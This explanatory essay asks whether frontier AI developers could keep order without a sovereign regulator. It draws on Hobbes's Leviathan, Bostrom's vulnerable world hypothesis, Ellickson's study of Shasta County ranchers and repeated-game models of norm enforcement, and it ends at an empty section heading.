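# How close-knit groups keep order without law, and whether frontier AI developers could

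## The claim that order needs a sovereign, and how to test it

Informal order exists when people settle most disputes and deter most wrongdoing through rules they enforce on each other, with little help from courts or police. Lawyers, economists and historians have described it among Californian cattle ranchers, whalers, medieval merchants and diamond traders. These cases seem to contradict an old claim in political theory that lasting order needs a sovereign, meaning a single authority able to impose rules by force on everyone in its territory. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave that claim its classic form in 1651. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use a similar argument to call for concentrated control over the most dangerous AI systems. Their opponents can point to the ranchers and traders and ask whether a handful of AI companies could also keep order among themselves.

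### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, starts from rough equality. People differ in strength and wit, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something only one can have become enemies. Hobbes calls this competition, and distrust ("diffidence") follows from it. Someone who plants and builds must expect others to join forces and take the farm, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger.

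The safest course is then to strike first. Hobbes calls this "anticipation", which means mastering as many other people as one can, until nobody has enough power left to be a threat. Even peaceable people have reason to do this, because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake, and a person who only defends will not last long against rivals who keep growing. Hobbes adds a third cause of quarrel, glory, meaning fights over slights and reputation, but his argument rests mostly on competition and distrust.

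The war that results need not involve much fighting. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War likewise lasts as long as people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has any assurance that they won't. It does harm even on quiet days, because nobody farms, builds or trades when they cannot count on keeping the proceeds.

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* in the Standard Ebooks edition, Hobbes explains why people can't get out of this situation just by promising to leave each other alone. Such a promise is a covenant, an agreement in which at least one side is trusted to perform later. With no power set over both sides, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so puts himself at an enemy's mercy. Any reasonable suspicion therefore voids the agreement.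 Hobbes thinks only two things could make people keep their promises, pride in keeping one's word and fear of the consequences of breaking it. He considers pride too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or command, so promises have to rest on fear, which requires someone to be afraid of.

Hobbes sums this up in chapter 17 as "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and concludes that people must hand all their power to one man or one assembly. He also rejects two less drastic solutions. A small band gives no security, because when numbers are small, a few more people on one side are enough to win, which invites attack. An alliance against a common enemy does not last, because the members fall out over their differing interests once the enemy has gone.

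### The Foole

In chapter 15 (*Of Other Laws of Nature* in the Standard Ebooks edition), a character Hobbes calls the Foole makes the best objection to Hobbes's view. The Foole asks why he should keep a covenant when he would gain by breaking it. He presses the point hardest in cases like seizing a kingdom, where the gain is so large that the winner could ignore other people's power as well as their reproaches.

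Hobbes's reply covers only cases where the other party has already performed or where some power exists to compel performance. He excludes promises where neither side has any security, because he does not count them as covenants. In the cases he does cover, he argues that breaking a covenant is against reason, because nobody survives a condition of war alone and so everyone needs confederates. A known covenant-breaker can enter or stay in a defensive group only if the other members make a mistake, and a sensible person does not stake his life on other people's mistakes. Hobbes answers the would-be usurper that he cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does, he teaches others to try the same.

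In Hobbes's main reply, private parties rather than a sovereign punish the cheat, by refusing to deal with him. So even Hobbes sketches how a group might discipline its members without a state. This discipline works only if the cheat needs the others and they find out what he did. It fails if the breach leaves him stronger than everyone else put together, because he then no longer needs them. In that case Hobbes can say only that the breach is unlikely to succeed and sets a bad example.

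### The argument applied to AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The case for putting all such companies under one authority draws on a more general argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

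The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things.
- No dependable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

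Of Bostrom's types of vulnerability, "Type-2a" is the closest to Hobbes. In this type, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so. His example is a world in which a nuclear first strike would reliably disarm the other side. Even if neither power wants war, each might attack for fear that the other will move first, which is what Hobbes called anticipation. In a note, Bostrom extends the idea to a race to build machine superintelligence, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody less careful.

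The extension removes an exception that Hobbes had allowed. Hobbes recognized that sovereigns have no sovereign over them, and described kings as standing like gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. He thought this tolerable because the kings' standoff still protected their subjects' work. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently destructive technology would make it intolerable. He holds that effective global governance would solve the problem. For the purposes of the hypothesis alone, he thinks a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

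The strongest argument that AI developers need a sovereign is that one developer's mistake or ambition could cause a catastrophe. A penalty afterwards couldn't compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe, and the threat of one may not deter a developer that expects to win or misjudges its own system. A developer that holds back alone loses ground to those that carry on. On this argument, someone must therefore be able to stop all developers before a catastrophe happens.

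*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in October 2026, argues that compensation cannot work for existential harm. When a chemical plant explodes, the law can draw on liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds, but these all depend on the harm being one that money can make good. The piece concludes that only licensing, independent testing before deployment and a legal power to halt the activity will work. It dismisses as self-regulation the voluntary commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September. *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a reluctance to hold back alone. Company leaders say that only government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both point to a race with China. This resembles the problem Hobbes described, in which each party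 declines to perform first.

In one respect, this version is harder to answer than Hobbes's own. Ranchers can live with the occasional cheat. Most people would say that a group keeps good order if it deters nineteen breaches in twenty, unless the twentieth is a catastrophe.

The strength of the argument depends on its first premise, and informed people disagree about that premise. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks that if humanity built AI as fast and as easily as it could, the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of a takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will come to filter most of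 what people read and hear.

LeCun's worry also applies to the conclusion, whether or not one accepts the premise. Bostrom grants that a world authority would be a single point of failure if a bad ideology or interest group captured it. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and whether such an authority would be desirable overall. An American licensing law could stop American developers, so it would be a sovereign over them in Hobbes's sense. But it would not by itself stop developers elsewhere, which is where Bostrom's argument is strongest.

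### The reply: order from below

Some groups appear to keep order without a sovereign. Robert Ellickson, a law professor at Yale, made this reply famous through his study of ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California. In a review of the resulting book, Caplan (1992) summed up its thesis as going one step beyond the familiar idea that law can exist without legislation, to the claim that order can exist without law. Neighbours fall back on common-sense rules partly because learning the law and going through formal procedures is so burdensome.

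Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, argues against the view that the state is the only creator of property rights. He calls this view legal centralism, a label he takes from the economist Oliver Williamson, and lists Hobbes among the scholars who have at times held it. His counterexample is whalers, who worked out for themselves who owned a disputed whale.

Ellickson predicts that members of a close-knit group will tend to develop rules for ordinary problems that maximise the members' combined wealth. His prediction does not cover the welfare of non-members or problems with extraordinary stakes. Caplan, a sympathetic reader, complained that Ellickson had no economic theory of how good rules drive out bad ones.

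A group is close-knit, in Ellickson's sense, when its members have continuing dealings that give each of them enough power and information to discipline the others. The dealings, the power and the information are all necessary. For example, two companies may follow each other's every move but lack the power to discipline each other because neither has anything to withhold.

A norm is a rule that members of a group follow and enforce on each other without the state. People also use the word for whatever is merely usual. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, reserve it for regular behaviour that people support at least partly because they think it right, and call the rest convention. Driving on the right began as a convention, but once everybody expected it, people came to think that driving on the left was wrong as well as foolish. Attitudes are hard to observe from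 outside, so enforcement is a better sign of a norm for an assessor. McAdams and Rasmusen quote Ellickson's test: the best evidence that a rule is in force is that people routinely punish those they catch breaking it. By that test, a safety practice that every frontier developer happens to follow is not a norm until one of them drops it and the others punish that developer for doing so.

The payment is a sanction, which is a penalty that someone imposes for a breach. A breach, or defection, means breaking a norm for one's own gain while others keep it. McAdams and Rasmusen list sanctions ranging from gossip and insults, through shunning, boycotts and exclusion, to destruction of property and violence. When the injured party imposes the sanction without calling on an official, it is called self-help.

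### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite the ranchers or the whalers against Hobbes may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

*Order without courts* means that members of a group settle their disputes without suing, although they live under a working state and could sue. The study of Shasta County is evidence of this kind of order.

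*Order without any state in the background* is a much stronger claim, and Hobbes denied it. Establishing it would require a group whose members would keep their word even if no court, sheriff or navy existed. The whalers come closer than the ranchers because they met on the high seas, but even they could sue at home. Ellickson found about a dozen reported Anglo-American cases over the ownership of a whale, and the judges consistently deferred to whalers' customs when a party could prove them. So the whalers made their own rules, which is enough to refute legal centralism as Ellickson defines it. But the cases don't show whether the whalers would have kept those rules with no state behind them, so Hobbes could accept this evidence without giving up his main point.

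*Order that is good for outsiders* is also distinct. A price-fixing cartel may have excellent internal discipline, but its customers would be better off if it had none. Ellickson's hypothesis concerns only the members' wealth, and in his first analysis of the whalers he assumes that they ignored the risk of depleting the stock of whales.

The argument for a sovereign over AI is mainly about outsiders, since most of the people a catastrophe would hurt do not work for a frontier developer. Perfect harmony among the developers would not answer it unless their norms also limited the dangers they impose on everyone else. When the developers are in different countries, the argument also depends on whether order can hold without a state that governs them all.

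### Six questions for an assessor

Judging whether a particular group can keep order by itself, and whether that order is worth relying on, requires answering six questions.

1. **How closely are the members tied?** They need dealings that will continue and that each would be sorry to lose. Power has to be spread widely enough that no member can shrug off the rest.
2. **Do members punish breaches?** Sanctions usually cost something to impose, and each member would rather that another bore the cost. Past cases of punishment are worth more as evidence than pledges.
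3. **Can members see breaches?** Hobbes's reply to the Foole works only against a known breaker.
4. **Do the stakes, or a last round, overwhelm the penalty?** A member may break a norm because the prize exceeds anything the others could take away, or because no later dealings remain in which they could take it. The second temptation is the last-round problem.
5. **What law stands behind the group?** Courts and officials influence private dealings even when nobody calls on them, an effect that lawyers call the shadow of the law. An assessor who overlooks it will credit the group with order that the state supplies.
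6. **Who outside the group pays?** Members have every reason to stop the harms they do to each other. They have much less reason to stop harms that land on strangers, who may have no dealings with them to withdraw.

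## How to work out whether keeping a norm pays

Three of these questions, on continuing ties, visible breaches and high stakes, bear on the same calculation. Someone tempted to break a norm compares the gain now with what the others could take away later. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, provides a way to calculate this. Nobody can measure the quantities exactly for a real group, but the calculation still shows how far a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

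### One deal, then many

The basic model is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version McAdams and Rasmusen use, the police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves eight. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve eight years when they could have served one.

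Two traders who exchange promises can face the same problem. The table gives one trader's payoff from a single deal.

| | The other keeps faith | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps faith** | 1 | −L |
| **Cheats** | T | 0 |

T, the payoff to a lone cheat, is greater than 1, and L, the victim's loss, is greater than 0. A trader therefore does better by cheating, whether the partner is honest (T instead of 1) or also cheats (0 instead of −L). If the traders meet only once and nobody else will hear of it, both cheat and both get 0, as Hobbes expected of covenants that nobody enforces.

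Suppose instead that they deal with each other round after round, without knowing which round will be the last. Each cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. Whether this works depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round is worth relative to this one.

A trader who keeps faith for good earns 1 now, d for the next round, d² for the one after, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). A trader who cheats earns T now and nothing afterwards. Keeping faith pays when

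1/(1 − d) ≥ T.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 1 ≥ T − Td, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − 1)/T.

If cheating yields twice as much as honesty (T = 2), d must be at least 0.5. If it yields ten times as much, d must be at least 0.9, and if it yields a hundred times as much, at least 0.99.

The value of the next round relative to this one, d, depends on how long people must wait for it and how likely it is to happen. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, delay alone makes d about 0.99 for people who deal monthly and about 0.39 for people who deal once a decade. If delay alone would make d 0.95, but the next round has only a 90 per cent chance of happening, d is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A trader who expects to go bankrupt next month therefore has a low d, even if he is patient.

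The calculation also assumes that a cheat earns nothing once his partner drops him. If he can earn u per round elsewhere, he loses only 1 − u per round, and the condition becomes d ≥ (T − 1)/(T − u). With T = 2, an outside income of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67, and one of 0.9 raises it to 0.91. Once u reaches 1, as it does for Hobbes's successful usurper, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

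### When some cheating goes unseen

We have assumed so far that the victim always knows he was cheated, but often he doesn't, because the damage shows up late or could have had an innocent cause. Let q be the probability that the other side catches any given round of cheating. Until he is caught, the cheat earns T every round, and afterwards he earns nothing.

Call the value of this plan V. It consists of T now plus a 1 − q chance of being in the same position next round, discounted by d:

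V = T + d(1 − q)V, so V = T/(1 − d + dq).

Keeping faith is still worth 1/(1 − d), so it pays when

1/(1 − d) ≥ T/(1 − d + dq).

Cross-multiplying gives 1 − d + dq ≥ T − Td. Collecting the terms in d gives d(T − 1 + q) ≥ T − 1, and therefore

d ≥ (T − 1)/(T − 1 + q).

Cheating once and then keeping the norm leads to the same threshold, so a cheat gains nothing by stopping after one violation. The table shows how high d has to be.

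| Payoff to a lone cheat | Always caught (q = 1) | One round in four (q = 0.25) | One round in ten (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| T = 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| T = 5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| T = 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the only reason to discount the future is that the dealings may end, the row for T = 2 means that the traders must expect at least two, five or eleven rounds, counting the present one, depending on the chance of detection. The threshold depends only on the ratio of T − 1 to q, so halving the chance of detection raises it exactly as much as doubling the extra gain from cheating. A group that can't reduce that gain can lower the threshold just as well by improving its inspections, at least until it catches every breach.

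False accusations also make honesty less worthwhile. Suppose that an honest trader has a probability e of being wrongly accused in each round, and that an accusation ends the relationship. Then even very patient traders can expect only 1/e rounds of honest dealing, worth 1 each, compared with 1/q rounds of cheating, worth T each. Honesty is the better choice only if q is more than T times e. With T = 2, the group must be more than twice as likely to catch a cheat as to accuse an honest member, so permanent exclusion is a risky penalty when evidence is poor.

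### From pairs to communities

Most members of a trading community don't deal with the same partner every week. Suppose a trader has T = 2 and a d of 0.95 from one deal to the next, but meets any particular partner only every fiftieth deal. If only the victim punishes him for cheating, his effective discount factor is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.08, so he cheats. He stays honest if whoever he meets next will punish him, because the discount factor is then 0.95.

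Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove that this can work however the traders are paired, even if a cheat never meets his victim again. Their Theorem 1 uses a strategy they call adjusted tit-for-tat. In ordinary tit-for-tat, a player starts honestly and then copies what his partner did last time. In the adjusted version, a trader also starts honestly, but then cheats any partner who broke the strategy in the previous round, provided he followed it himself in that round. Otherwise he is honest.

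A trader who cheats therefore meets someone in the next round who cheats him in return. He is supposed to play honestly in that round anyway. He loses L by doing so, but regains his good standing. The penalty lasts one round, so it is much milder than the permanent break between the two traders above.

Two temptations could upset the arrangement:

- **A trader in good standing might cheat.** Over this round and the next, honesty earns 1 + d. Cheating earns T now and −L next round, or T − dL. Honesty pays if d ≥ (T − 1)/(1 + L).
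- **An offender might refuse his punishment.** If he accepts it, he gets −L now and 1 next round, or −L + d. If he cheats again, he gets 0 now and takes the punishment next round instead, which is worth −dL. Accepting pays if d ≥ L/(1 + L).

The theorem's condition is that d must be at least as large as both of these fractions. Then nobody gains by departing from the strategy at any point, even after a breach, provided that everyone else sticks to it. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium. A harsher penalty deters breaches better but gives offenders more reason to dodge it. With T = 2 and L = 1, both fractions are 0.5. Raising L to 3 changes them to 0.25 and 0.75, so it becomes harder to make offenders accept their punishment than to deter the first breach.

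Theorem 1 requires each trader to know whether the stranger he meets broke the rules last round. A report that the stranger cheated somebody is not enough, because he may have been punishing an offender, as the strategy requires. Milgrom and colleagues cite the economist Michihiro Kandori's finding that players need at least two rounds of each partner's history to sustain honesty in this game. They doubt that long-distance merchants could have known so much unaided, and their account of medieval merchant judges describes how an institution might have supplied this information. They add that the information need not be perfect if the temptation to cheat is small and future trade is valuable, which is the trade-off in the table of thresholds.

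### Why anyone bothers to punish

Everybody benefits from a sanction whether or not they helped to impose it, so members are tempted to leave the sanctioning to others. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, illustrate this second-order problem with litter. If people won't go to the trouble of keeping the streets clean, why would they go to the trouble of enforcing a norm against littering?

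Punishing an offender sometimes benefits the punisher. In Theorem 1, the punisher cheats the offender and receives the payoff T, so he needs no other incentive. But this is partly because the theorem uses the prisoner's dilemma. A merchant who joins a boycott gives up a trade that may well have been profitable, and Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that he will be reluctant to do so.

Their more general answer is that a merchant who fails to punish when he should becomes an offender himself, and the next merchant he meets will punish him. That merchant faces the same threat if he fails to punish, and so on indefinitely. The logic is sound, but the threat works only if others can see who failed to punish.

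The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested a version of this idea in a 1986 computer simulation. Each of twenty agents could break a norm, which gained it 3 points and made every other agent lose 1. An agent that saw the breach could give up 2 points to take 9 from the offender. More successful strategies became more common with each generation. Under these rules, the norm tended to collapse because agents lost too much by punishing. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", which let agents also give up 2 points to take 9 from any agent that had seen a breach and not punished it. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm took hold every time.

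Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Their results matched his after 100 generations, but over the long run the norm usually collapsed. When a norm holds, agents risk only breaches that are very unlikely to be seen. Leniency towards those breaches is equally hard to see, so lenient agents go unpunished and avoid the loss they would take by punishing others. Enforcement then weakens until agents can again gain by cheating openly.

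Axelrod's payoffs had also favoured the metanorm. In one round an agent could gain 3 from a breach but face penalties of up to 3,078 for leniency. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for leniency and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. Oddly, raising the gain from a breach from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because more frequent breaches kept exposing the agents that did not punish. That result depended on assuming that the agents keenest to punish cheats were also the keenest to punish leniency.

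These agents copy what succeeds and never plan ahead, so the simulation is a poor forecast of what a well-advised company would do. But the collapse has a more general cause, which is that low visibility weakens a norm by hiding both breaches and the failure to punish them. A long quiet period may mean that a norm is working, or that nobody has had to enforce it lately and nobody would if they had to.

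The third answer is that some punishment requires no sacrifice from the punisher. McAdams (1997), in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, starts from the fact that people want others to think well of them. A person can think badly of someone without giving anything up, so nobody has to be rewarded or threatened into it. Each loss of esteem may be tiny, but McAdams argues that the effects can build up as people try not to look deviant or compete to look heroic. He and Rasmusen later wrote in a survey that a norm can arise this way if most people approve or disapprove of some conduct, there is a risk that others will detect it, and more or less everybody knows both of these things.

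Brennan and Pettit call the second-order problem a pseudo-problem for this reason, which seems too strong. Cowen (2002) analysed enforcement through esteem, assuming that people give up nothing by supplying it, and still found that norms generally get too little enforcement. Brennan and Pettit's own account also suggests that esteem is better at protecting an established norm than at starting one. People judge each other against what is usual, so a dog owner who leaves a mess attracts far more scorn where most owners clean up. Disapproval affects an organisation only through the people who run it, work for it or buy from it.

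Guilt can deter cheating without an outside punisher, even when q is zero. In the formulas, it lowers T. If someone would gain 2 by cheating but would feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 0.5, his real temptation is 1.5. But McAdams and Rasmusen point out that if the material gain rises while guilt stays the same, more people will break the norm. Guilt that prevents everyday cheating may therefore not be enough when the gain is very large.

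### What the folk theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 is one of a family of results called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew the idea long before anyone published a proof. Roughly, if players are patient enough and can see what the others do, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others could force on him. Milgrom and colleagues cite a 1986 proof by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that covers virtually all repeated games, whatever the number of players or the size of the payoffs.

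This result proves that cooperation can last if everybody already expects it, but not that repeated dealings produce cooperation. Universal cheating is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor, because nobody gains by being the only honest trader. So two groups with the same T, d and q can end up in opposite states, depending on their history and what their members expect of each other. An assessor who finds that d is below the threshold can conclude that this kind of punishment won't sustain the norm. Clearing the threshold shows only that the norm could survive, so the assessor then has to look at how the members actually behave.

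The theorem also gives no reason to expect good norms rather than bad ones. McAdams and Rasmusen note that market competition might not end racial discrimination where social norms require it. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) describes computational experiments in which incentives to contribute to a shared good sometimes led groups to adopt a norm against contributing. The outcome depended on how much the incentives were worth, how much members had to compete for them and how strongly members influenced each other.

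The formulas count only the members' own payoffs. Suppose two companies know about each other's accidents and both keep quiet. Silence earns each 1 a round, and the first to go public would gain 2 once and end the arrangement. They are in the same position as the two honest traders and can keep the secret as long as d is at least 0.5, however much the accidents harm everyone else.

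## Cattle trespass among ranchers in Shasta County

The economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbouring farmer's crops. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the size of the herd and the quality of the fences would be the same whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage, because the two would strike whatever deal left them best off together. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) tested this by asking ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, in the far north of California, what they did about stray cattle. He later expanded the article into the book *Order Without Law* (1991).

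### Two sets of rules in one county

Shasta County suited the test because the law there varied from place to place. Most of the countryside was open range, where an owner did not have to pay for damage his cattle did when they wandered onto unfenced land, even if he had been careless. In closed range he had to pay whether or not he was at fault, which lawyers call strict liability. The county's elected Board of Supervisors gained the power to close parts of the range in 1945 and had used it dozens of times.

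Even under the open-range rule, an owner had to pay if he drove his cattle onto someone's land on purpose, or if they broke through a "lawful fence" around the whole property. Three tight strands of barbed wire on firm posts counted as a lawful fence.

In December 1973 the Board voted 4 to 1 to close 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain. Some ranchers leased nearby mountain forest for summer grazing and let their cattle roam it. The cattle came down into hayfields and gardens, and they got into the alfalfa of one farmer, John Woodbury, more than a dozen times that summer. Ranchers who resented the closure named the area "Caton's Folly", after John Caton, the local supervisor who had voted for it.

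Ellickson concentrated on the southern boundary of Caton's Folly. People lived on both sides, so he could compare neighbours under different rules, and part of the open side had just avoided being closed too. The boundary was also nearly arbitrary. It ran straight for eight miles across foothills and mountain forest, and few of the people who had asked for the closure lived near it. If residents had drawn it to separate careful ranchers from careless ones, any difference in behaviour might have come from the ranchers rather than the law.

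Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small rural plots that earned little or no income. The rest were with judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters, county officials and others who dealt with stray cattle. He checked what people told him against court files and aerial photographs. The sample was small and not random. He admits that it probably contained too many cooperative people, so the study may overstate how much residents cooperated.

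### What people thought the law was

Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range. He suspected this share was unusually high, because the area had just been through a bitter fight over a closure petition. The landowners understood much less well what the difference meant. Most believed the cattle owner "had the rights" in open range and the victim had them in closed range, with no exceptions. None thought that a rancher who deliberately herded cattle across other people's open-range land might be breaking the law. Lawyers and insurance adjusters were less well informed in some respects. They tended to think a victim in closed range had to prove negligence, and they knew almost nothing about where the closed areas were.

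These mistakes made little difference to how people handled strays, because they didn't apply the law. Nearly all believed that an owner is responsible for what his animals do, in open and closed range alike. Kevin O'Hara, a rancher (the study changes the names of private individuals), had to persuade a neighbour to take money for a ruined corn crop. He "felt responsible", and said he would have felt the same under either rule. Ellickson found no dispute over strays in which the legal status of the land had affected the settlement.

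Coase was therefore right that changing the rule would not change the fences, but for the wrong reason. In his account, people know the law and bargain around it because bargaining is easy. In Shasta County, learning and using the law was more trouble than most trespasses were worth, so people ignored it and relied on norms they could easily enforce.

### From a phone call to a lawsuit

After an isolated trespass, good manners called for the victim to telephone the animal's owner, who took the call as a favor because he had a valuable animal on the loose. The owner then fetched it, apologised and thanked the victim. If the animal had joined the victim's herd, it might stay for weeks or months until the next round-up and eat $10 to $100 worth of feed. The ranchers with the largest operations Ellickson interviewed had never charged or been charged for this feed. People put up with small losses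 partly because wild deer ate their grass all the time, and partly because most of them expected their own animals to stray eventually.

Where the losses ran mostly one way, the victim kept a mental account. Neighbours also dealt with each other over water, controlled burns, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so an owner could make up for his cattle's damage by helping with something else. Some people preferred to be owed. When stray cattle ate six or seven tons of Larry Brennan's hay, worth $300 to $500, he turned down the owner's offer of replacement hay, partly because he wanted the owner in his debt. In repeated-game terms, these overlapping dealings raise the discount factor by bringing the next round closer, and they give each neighbour more cooperation to withhold.

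If an owner's debts kept growing, his neighbours gossiped about him. Gossip worked best on families who had ranched there for generations and meant to stay. One resident deliberately spread gossip about a rancher who had been rude while collecting his strays, and got an apology.

The next step was to act against the animals, or threaten to. Two people admitted to herding strays to a place very inconvenient for the owner. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill an animal if it came back, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. One rancher, plagued by a neighbour's bull, told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate it. The official replied that he "would have deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated the bull. Ellickson could not tell how often people went this far, but he thought the fear that they would was one of the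 main reasons for order. Killing a neighbour's livestock is a crime in California, so the norms depended partly on an illegal sanction.

Long-time ranchers prided themselves on not going to officials. Ranchette owners, who were less likely to recognise a brand, were more willing to call the county's animal control officer. He would find the animal's owner and ask him to take it home. His office impounded one cow between 1980 and 1982.

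Complaints to a county supervisor had more effect, because supervisors had the legal power to close the range. Norman Wagoner, a former supervisor, used to call the local ranchers together and advise them to put pressure on the offender or risk a closure.

Claims for money were rare. The two main insurers received fewer than ten claims a year for trespass damage in the county, typically for shrubs trampled by a neighbour's horse. An adjuster with twenty years' experience could not remember one from a rancher. In most years nobody sued over stray livestock. Ellickson found two disputes in his study area in which the victim had gone to a lawyer, and only one of them led to a lawsuit. Both victims had first tried and failed to settle privately.

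### Fences and road accidents

Fences cost much more than the feed a stray cow eats. In 1982 the materials for a mile of four-strand barbed wire cost about $2,000, and a contractor charged at least as much again to put it up. The law sometimes lets a landowner who builds a boundary fence recover part of the cost from his neighbour. An anonymous review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten reports that cattlemen generally did not know this and would have ignored it if they had. They talked to the neighbour first, and usually split the materials and labour roughly by how many cattle each kept near the fence. Ranchers did not ask crop farmers to pay for keeping cattle out. Each side did repairs without billing the other, and complained only if the other had done nothing for years.

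Insurers and courts settled who paid for road accidents, because these often involved strangers. A trucker passing through has no ongoing exchange of favors with a rancher and no reason to care about local gossip. As Astral Codex Ten explains, it made little or no difference whether the range was designated open or closed, though ranchers believed that in open range "the motorist buys the cow". Ranchers whose cases went to court either settled or lost. One couple with too little insurance lost $100,000 after a driver hit three of their cattle in open range.

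Ranchers also sued strangers. *Beastly Neighbors*, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson's 1993 review of the book, notes that one rancher and his brother filed numerous small claims against motorists who had killed their cattle. The book treats the rancher as a deviant, but adds that suing truckers was not entirely out of place, because they came from "another subculture".

Because the ranchers wrongly thought a closure would make them liable to drivers for road accidents, they were reluctant to run loose cattle in closed range. After 1973 many of the ranchers who leased forest near Round Mountain gave up their leases. Ellickson reports that Woodbury, who had found cattle in his field almost weekly that year, had only a couple of trespasses a year by the early 1980s. The closure had no visible effect on the norm about strays, but it probably reduced the number of strays, so Shasta County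 is poor evidence that law doesn't matter.

### Frank Ellis

The norms failed to restrain a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. He moved to the county in about 1973, bought a 2,500-acre ranch near the hamlet of Oak Run and, in 1978, took over managing another 20 square miles of pasture. By 1981 his men were running 2,000 to 3,000 cattle at large in an area where nearly every other rancher used fences. They drove the herds across other people's land and let them graze there. At least eight ranchette owners put up fences specifically to keep his cattle out.

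Ellis did not care what the ranchette owners said about him. They then complained to the county Cattlemen's Association, guessing that he would care about his reputation among other big ranchers, but he did not care about that either. The association's president later said that informal pressure would not work on Ellis because he hadn't been in the county long enough. According to one resident, some people stole his cattle. Doug Heinz, a ranchette owner, penned three of Ellis's animals for three months and sued him for $750 to cover damage and feed. Ellis countersued for more than $11,000 and accused Heinz of shooting two of his cows, which Heinz denied. They settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid.

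In the spring of 1981 Caton threatened to support a closure around Oak Run unless Ellis fenced three miles of road where his cattle endangered drivers. Ellis promised to build the fence but did not. That autumn Heinz circulated a petition to close 96 square miles, including all the land Ellis controlled, and he and his allies collected 42 signatures. A local sheep rancher collected 146 for a counter-petition, and the Cattlemen's Association collected 24 for another. Caton reminded Ellis that his vote would depend on the fence. Ellis had built it by the hearing in February 1982, at a cost of perhaps $10,000. Caton then opposed the closure, and the Board rejected it unanimously.

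A threat to change the law had led to a fence after gossip had failed, but the fence mainly helped motorists. It did not protect Heinz and some of his neighbours, who lived between it and Ellis's ranch.

Falling beef prices finally forced Ellis out of the county in May 1982. He had bought hundreds of cattle on credit, and his banks began to seize them a week or two before the hearing. As a parting shot, he ordered his men to destroy the fence.

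Ellis's neighbours could see what he was doing and many of them tried to punish him, but they had too little power over him. He had hired hands, a lawyer on retainer and, for a time, bank credit, so he could do without their goodwill. In the model, u is the income a cheat can still earn after his partners drop him, and Ellis's u was high until his credit ran out.

The closure petition was also a clumsy sanction, because it would have changed the law for every rancher in the area to punish one. Brennan drafted the main counter-petition, even though Ellis's cattle had eaten his hay. Ellickson also attributes the lopsided count to Heinz's hot temper and lack of roots in the area.

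### The welfare hypothesis

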